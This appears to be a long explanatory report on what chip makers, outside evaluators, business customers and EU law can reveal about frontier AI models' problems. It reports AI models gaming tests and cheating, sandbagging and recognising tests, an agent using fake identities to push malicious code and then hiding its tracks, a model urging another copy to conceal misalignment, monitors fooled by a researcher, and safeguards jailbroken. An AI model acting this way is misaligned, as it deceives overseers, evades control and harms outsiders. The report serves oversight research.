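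According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software locates chips using readings from the servers and the time that messages take to travel. Timing works because no message can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A message has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

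A quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a cheat can delay an answer but can't speed it up. This assumes that the right chip is answering, and confirming that requires a secret that another machine can't copy. A slow answer could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. Silence is also ambiguous, since a smuggled chip and a broken one may both stop reporting. NVIDIA will therefore still need its inspections at customers' sites after delivery.

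Location checks also can't detect a forbidden customer using a chip from another country. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass any such check, which is why the Commerce Department's November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers.

The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that NVIDIA has sold. If it also sends back the power and memory readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, NVIDIA could look for large training runs across many cloud companies, which no single operator can do. But the new requirement doesn't apply to cloud companies in the United States, where the leading US developers do much of their training.

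### Reporting duties and commercial interests

NVIDIA announced its tracking requirement the day before Huang was questioned in the House. The requirement is company policy, so NVIDIA could relax it once the pressure eases. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that need an export licence. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip. On 2 December 2026 Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year, though he didn't name a bill. A narrower rule, which the Bureau issued in January 2025 after the Huawei discovery, already requires manufacturers to report on certain sales to less established chip designers.

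Without such a duty, a chip maker has little to gain from reporting a customer. It may lose the customer's future orders, and other customers may become less willing to let its engineers see their work. NVIDIA has also invested in developers, including OpenAI, which gives it the same conflict of interest as some cloud companies. When chips are scarce, NVIDIA loses less by refusing a sale, because someone else will buy the chips. NVIDIA has said that its compliance director will report to the board as well as to Huang, which should make it harder for NVIDIA to suppress a warning to protect a sale.

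TSMC had a stronger reason to speak up, because it might have broken the law itself by making Huawei's chips. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and US export authorities treat voluntary disclosure as grounds for leniency. NVIDIA would not have this incentive if one of its engineers learned that a US developer was rewarding a model for deception, because the chip sale would still be legal and export law would not require the company to tell anyone.

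## What can outside evaluators and red-team vendors see?

Chip makers and cloud companies can measure how much computing power a model used and still not know what the model can do. External evaluators' job is to look for warning signs in the model itself, often before its release. But the developer decides which version they get, how long they have to test it and, in many cases, what they may publish.

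Some evaluators, such as METR, mainly measure a model's abilities, while red-team vendors, such as Gray Swan, attack the model and its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does both. Its red team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a single attack method that got the model to give forbidden cybersecurity help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

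### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three parts: the model, information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access to the model, an evaluator can only send it inputs and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) on the evaluator's own data. "White-box" access opens the internals fully, including the network's activity as it runs.

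| What the evaluator gets | Warning signs it can reveal | What the evaluator can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Harmful answers that get past the safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and anything before release |
| An early version (black-box) | Dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses, in time to delay the release | Rare behaviour, and abilities that the tests don't bring out |
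| A version without safeguards (black-box) | Abilities that refusals and filters would hide | How well the safeguards work |
| Raw chain of thought (black-box) | Cheating, deliberate underperformance, signs that the model recognises a test | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning and output probabilities (grey-box) | Abilities that a little extra training brings out, and very unlikely answers | Much of what happens inside the network |
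| Full internals (white-box) | Hidden behaviour that no prompt has triggered | What the developer meant to reward |
| Internal documents | Known incidents, weak tests, dangerous subjects in the training data | Anything the developer leaves out |

A model's chain of thought can show evaluators warning signs that its answers don't. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. In Apollo's scenario, high scores might lead OpenAI to block the model's release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the good result.

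Grey-box access helps with behaviour that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a less than 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Some developers have let evaluators see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for each possible next piece of text. An evaluator can add these up over a dangerous answer to get the logarithm of its probability, without waiting for the model to produce it. But the evaluator has to think of the answer first, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in thousands of ways.

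Internal documents are the best way for an outsider to learn a model's training objective. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes how the developer selected its data and which contractors supplied the human-generated data. An evaluator who found strange behavior in the finished model could then look for the vendor whose tasks might have caused it.

A test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it if the evaluators had little time or computing power. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest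 amount tested.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels, which they match to the wording of the EU code. Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, which they consider the minimum under the code. Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's own tests, and they think developers could offer it now. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so developers may have granted more access in private.

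Developers' main objection is security. Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size, and an evaluator that serves several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators query a model's internals through an interface while keeping the weights on their own machines.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

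In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was black-box access with some internal information.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests its work had to pass. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

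How evaluators count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 20 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If they exclude the cheating attempts, the model succeeds on three of six, which puts the horizon at 20 hours but bases the estimate on six attempts instead of ten.

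METR's real estimates were much further apart.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not call any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The standard method gives the narrowest range, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the same correction cut the estimate only from about 13 hours to 6.

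METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so an independent evaluator's main conclusion about the model's abilities relied partly on the developer's own figures.

The cheating was a warning sign, and OpenAI told METR about other warning signs from its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

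This argument is reasonable, but it means that a clean result next time could come from a safer model or from one that hides its behaviour better. METR acknowledges that evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### OpenAI's right to block publication

METR did this work under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information and intellectual property. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied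 on non-public information.

METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers can share technical details more readily if they know the details will go no further, and that it is fair for them to check a report for trade secrets. METR also wanted to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It advised readers not to treat the result as robust oversight or rely on METR for accountability.

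That advice matters because a right to block publication could distort what the public sees. The incidents OpenAI shared happened to support a fairly reassuring conclusion. If they had supported an alarming one, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it, and readers might never have known. METR's account is still useful evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lack of an alarming report about some other model would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

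OpenAI's usual terms are similarly strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve every publication in writing. The contract's terms are confidential, and so is anything an evaluator produces with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Under this wording, a launch lifts this confidentiality only for results from the public version. Developers don't normally release the version without safeguards, so the most informative results about a model's dangerous abilities could stay secret after the launch.

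In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets. The excerpt also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but that exception does not clearly cover an evaluator who warns a regulator without being asked.

### METR's report on four developers

METR had negotiated better terms for a broader project, published in May. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information on how they used AI internally, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

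METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information could appear in the public version. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their feedback.

Any participating company could also leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell from the published list of four participants whether another company joined and then withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

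METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with AI companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though an overseer would probably have wanted them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher acted in place of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The weakness lay in Anthropic's own systems,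 so nobody could have discovered it by questioning a model through an interface.

### AISI and Mythos 5

An evaluator that runs tests on its own computers can also see what a model does to the outside world. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them and retrieve protected data. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cybersecurity filters were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

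An evaluation team found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

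AISI then searched all 122 runs, which involved seven models. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

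These percentages are not reliable rates. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with a correct prompt, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior.

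AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert, which was much faster than most of the disclosures in earlier sections. It had already told GitHub, which hosted the code, and contacted others who were affected. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the same day that it was conducting its own investigation. AISI could not easily have stayed silent, since strangers had already seen the agent's work on a public website. But it also disclosed its own failings, including the faulty prompts and the lack of any monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

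Outside experts faulted the monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

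In August AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. AISI (2026) published an investigation of that question on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published a separate analysis. For the technical report behind AISI's account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

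AISI could therefore establish a lot from the outside, but it could not search Anthropic's training data for the cause. Anthropic had done such a search for other incidents, in which its models reached the internet during tests that an outside partner had built and misconfigured. It examined the model's internal activity and the training records but found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. An outside evaluator with white-box access would have more evidence, but might still not find the cause.

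Those incidents also showed that preparing for an outside investigation can reveal problems a company missed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's agreement for this investigation lasts eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it, and it lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

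### New rules for outside testers

Both developers changed their rules after these incidents. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. This is sensible, since a partner's mistake had exposed real companies to attack, but small evaluators may struggle to meet strict security rules.

OpenAI had mostly brought in outsiders shortly before a release. According to 杨's *OpenAI新举措* ("OpenAI's new initiative"), the company said in September 2026 that it would also let them assess training and internal evaluations. It was talking to two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which it had already asked to investigate its models' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

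OpenAI wants assessors to review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists questions the assessors would ask, including whether training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. This could let outsiders see training objectives directly, which so far only the developer's staff and some of its data suppliers have been able to do. OpenAI also proposed grey-box access for testing safeguards. In return, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

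On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to work under the new arrangements. Their staff will use a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols also cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and a disclosure period before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce expects to publish its conclusions.

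OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme did not meet the promise, but welcomed credible assessors doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow.

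Six weeks on site is a big improvement on a few days with an interface, but it still gives an assessor less access than an employee has. That gap matters most for problems that nobody expected. Anthropic's staff found the faulty login tasks while reviewing training records, which an assessor with an agreed list of questions might never have opened.

### Government, non-profit and paid evaluators

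Evaluators differ in who pays them, but all of them need the developer's cooperation.

| | Government institute | Non-profit | Paid vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI | METR | A company testing under OpenAI's standard contract |
| Source of money | British government | Donors | The developer |
| Reason to hold back | Developers can withdraw access | Developers can withdraw access | The developer can withdraw access and future work |
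| Time | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Four weeks for the four-company report, eight or more for Anthropic's incidents | Whatever the contract provides |
| Publication | Reported the July incident within a week | OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol account, but no company could veto the four-company report | OpenAI has to approve in writing |

AISI is part of a government department and doesn't need developers' money. It gets models through voluntary agreements, as CTech notes, so a developer that disliked its reports could stop supplying its models. That would be public enough to embarrass the developer, which probably gives AISI more freedom than a small organisation has.

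OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. A vendor may still hope for another contract. An assessor that declines payment avoids that pressure but still depends on the company for access, as METR's caution about redactions and unflattering claims shows. METR's funding doesn't fully explain why its terms varied between projects. In May it could publish without any company's approval, but in June it needed OpenAI's. An overseer reading an evaluation should therefore first check who could have blocked its publication, then who paid for it.

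A developer can also decline outside scrutiny altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers and sent them a survey that included six questions on outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers, though its grade was only a C+. Of the four that did not answer, xAI got a D− for risk assessment and the other three failed. These four may still have outside testing, and missing information may have lowered some of the grades. But all four developers in METR's report also answered the survey, so outsiders are learning most about the companies that were already the most willing to be examined.

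## What can business customers see?

Business customers that have bought access to a model can examine it without special permission. Their staff can watch it do real work with the company's own files and tools, often for months. But they see only the finished product, and usually only after its release.

### What a customer's logs contain

A business customer can record everything that passes between its systems and the model, including the system prompt, the users' requests, the answers, the time and the model version. If the model works as an agent, the customer can also log its tool actions, such as the files it opens, the commands it runs and the websites it contacts. The customer can learn more from the tool log than from the answers, because the model may have used a bad method to get a good result.

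Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher at the company was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database instead of paying the required fee. Someone who read only the finished statistics might have been pleased with them, but the tool log would have shown where the data came from.

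A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that the more serious misbehaviour in its cybersecurity tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. The unpaid query was much milder, so it doesn't contradict that judgment. But it did happen during ordinary work, and customers' logs are the best place to find out how often such incidents happen outside Anthropic.

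Large customers also record rare behaviour that a short evaluation would miss. If a model gives a particular answer once in 10,000 attempts, a customer with 100,000 requests a day would record about ten such answers daily. But the customer may not notice them. If its staff read a random 100 requests a day, they would come across one of these answers about once every 100 days.

A customer's logs contain nothing about the rubrics and training environments that shaped the model, models the developer hasn't released, or what happens to other customers. They may include only a summary of the model's chain of thought, or none of it.

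The developer can search far more widely than its customers can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake. Customers learn about each other's problems mainly from what the developer publishes. For example, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes some of the misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026.

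An entry in the AI Incident Database describes an attacker linked to the Aurora ransomware group who used the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, against several organisations in April and May 2026. Journalists identified six affected companies but could not determine how much the AI had contributed to each break-in. The victims presumably had evidence of the attack on their own machines, but the record of what the attacker asked Claude to do was stored elsewhere.

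### Updates and hidden safeguards

Customers are often the first to notice that a model has become worse at their work. A careful customer runs the same set of tasks after every update. Suppose the model fails 10 of 500 tasks before an update and 25 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 100 comparisons. With 50 tasks, the same failure rates would mean one failure before and two or three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

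Even a clear result doesn't show whether the developer changed the model's weights, its safeguards or the software around it. In 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, many software developers complained that it performed worse (Fortune, 2026).

In June 2026 customers also objected to safeguards in Fable 5 that limited its help with building frontier language models. Users couldn't see these safeguards. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic then called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible.

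Anthropic's original reasoning had some merit, since a safeguard that people can study is easier to get around. But a customer who tested Fable 5 on AI research might have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability, and so given an overseer false reassurance about one of the abilities that matter most.

Developers' documents are often too general for a customer to check. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that post-training was meant to make the model "helpful, honest, and harmless". A customer can at least use its logs to see how often the model falls short of that aim in one job.

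### The first complaints about Sydney

Users reported one of the best-known chatbot failures about 11 weeks before Microsoft launched the chatbot to the wider public. On 23 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted a complaint on Microsoft's public support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot had told Gupta "you are irrelevant and doomed".

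On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced its new Bing search engine with the same chatbot built in. The chatbot became notorious on 16 February, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation in which it called itself Sydney. Willison (2023) found all the same misbehaviour in the November thread, including arguments, gaslighting and an obsession with a fictional battle between the chatbot's creator and someone called Sophia.

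Gupta was a member of the public trying a test version, but Microsoft was a deployer, because it built Bing's chatbot on an OpenAI model. The complaint had to go from a forum to Microsoft's support staff, then to the Bing team, and perhaps to OpenAI.

One user's report about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney seems to have gone no further than customer service. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* describes a representative who replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Yet Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, later said Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining".

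Parakhin may have believed this, since nobody has shown that the post reached his team. The post's title misspelled the chatbot's name, so an employee searching the forum for "Sydney" might have missed it. It was also easy to dismiss. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened it, so the exchange could have looked like an angry customer provoking a machine. And nobody could tell from a single thread how often the chatbot behaved this way.

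Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reports that Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic found the post still on the forum in February 2023 and shared it with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. By then people knew what to look for. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, and only an archived copy of the thread remains.

A warning from a large company can get a much faster response. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Amazon had prompted the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced the decision to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. By September, vetted organisations were using a successor, Mythos 5.1. Amazon is Anthropic's reseller, cloud supplier and investor, so it is hard to tell in which role it gave the warning. An ordinary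 customer would not have such access to the White House.

### Claude, Palantir and the Minab strike

Customers can know far more than the developer about what a model is used for. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir would build the model into its platform, which would run on Amazon's cloud, so there would be two companies between Anthropic and the people using its model.

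On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that within a day the US military had hit 1,000 targets with the help of an AI platform running Claude. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

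The claims about this case have very different support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A missile hit the school and killed many children | Widely reported. Most reports estimate about 120 dead children, and Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* put all deaths at 150 or more |
| Outdated targeting data led to the strike | Officials described preliminary findings to the *New York Times*, but the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November |
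| The military's platform ran Claude | Press reports |
| Claude helped to select the school as a target | No public evidence, and Amodei says he doesn't know |

Some summaries blur these distinctions. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) makes a much stronger claim in its title than in its text, which says only that Claude was "reportedly" involved and that its exact use is uncertain. A researcher who counted such entries would count the Minab attack as a Claude incident, although nobody has publicly established that it was one.

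According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei also said that the use did not breach Anthropic's policies because "a human made that final call, not Claude". If he didn't know how the military had used the model, he was presumably relying on the customer's rules or assurances. A human decision is also a weak safeguard if the person approves a list of targets without time to check it. The Pentagon's investigation could reveal whether that happened at Minab.

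The Pentagon and Palantir probably have the records that would establish what role Claude played, such as the prompts, Claude's outputs and the source of the school's entry in the targeting data. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he releases the investigation. Anthropic could tell investigators how Claude tends to handle old or conflicting data, but it would need the customer's records to know whether that mattered in this case.

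### The false tip in Philadelphia

Some people who aren't customers also encounter a model's actions. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a message arrived at PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. It began, "I may have information regarding this case", and described seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder during an automated test at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content for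 the exercise and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The message went to spam, and the police have not explained why. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned what it was only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the website's records. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police nine days later. Anthropic says it alerted them on 8 October, a day later than the date the police give.

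The police had direct and detailed evidence from the first day, since the full text was in their files. A close reader might have found it odd, because the page contained no description of a suspect to match and the message asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty. But people also send the police vague and false tips, and even an officer who suspected a machine could not have traced the message to Anthropic. The record became useful when Anthropic came forward, because the police could then confirm that the tip existed and that nobody had acted on it.

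Companies hacked by an AI model may not notice. During Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude hacked three companies and took several hundred rows of data from one of them. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the companies did not know until Anthropic reviewed its own records. A lack of complaints from outsiders is therefore poor evidence that a model has not hacked them.

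If agents named their operator whenever they submitted a form, someone who received a strange message would at least know which company to ask. The Haiku 4.5 system card states that website owners can easily identify Anthropic's crawler, the program that collects pages for training data, but the message to the police had no such label.

### What enterprise terms allow

Contracts affect how long developers keep evidence. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Deleting data quickly protects patients' records and trade secrets and leaves less for hackers to steal. But Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip in its own test records. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, a developer with a 30-day limit would probably have deleted its copy before anyone looked, and investigators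 could have learned what happened only from the customer's log.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised not to train on business customers' data by default. Customers have good reasons to want this promise, but it removes one way the companies' researchers might notice strange behaviour. Unless an automatic check flags the conversation, the researchers may learn of the behaviour only if the customer reports it.

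Business customers can test how well a model does their work, but they have less freedom to attack its safeguards. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibited customers from bypassing its guardrails to obtain harmful output unless the company gave permission. Its commercial terms also prohibited reverse engineering and using the service to build a competing model. A customer that sent thousands of prompts to map a hidden safeguard could appear to be breaking one of these rules, and might lose the account its business relied on.

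A provider's terms on publishing test results can help others check them. In 2025 Amazon allowed its cloud customers to publish benchmarks of its services if they included everything needed to repeat the test. This rule works well for tests built from invented examples, but a hospital that found a failure when using real patients' records could hardly publish those records. It would have to build a similar test with invented records or keep the result to itself.

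### Duties and complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of "high-risk" systems to look for problems and report them. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the national authority, and stop using it.

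After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

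These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. Rules for the companies that provide general-purpose models kept their earlier dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Those companies can complain about a model provider, and the Commission can fine it | 2 August 2026 |
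| Deployers must monitor high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and report incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's duties for deployers probably wouldn't have covered any of this section's three main cases, even if they had been in force and the events had taken place in Europe. Sydney was unpleasant, but a search chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. The Philadelphia police weren't using Claude, and the tip caused no serious harm.

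The right to complain is broader in that it doesn't depend on an incident. Under Article 89, a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model, can complain to the Commission's AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The company must describe the facts, name the rules in question and explain why it thinks the provider broke them. It can include evidence it gathered itself, such as logs that conflict with the provider's documentation. Companies that only use a finished system don't have this right, but they can use the channels open to anyone.

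Article 89 sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer a complaint. A company that complains may therefore have to keep buying the model from the developer it accused, or rebuild its product on another model, before it learns whether the complaint succeeded.

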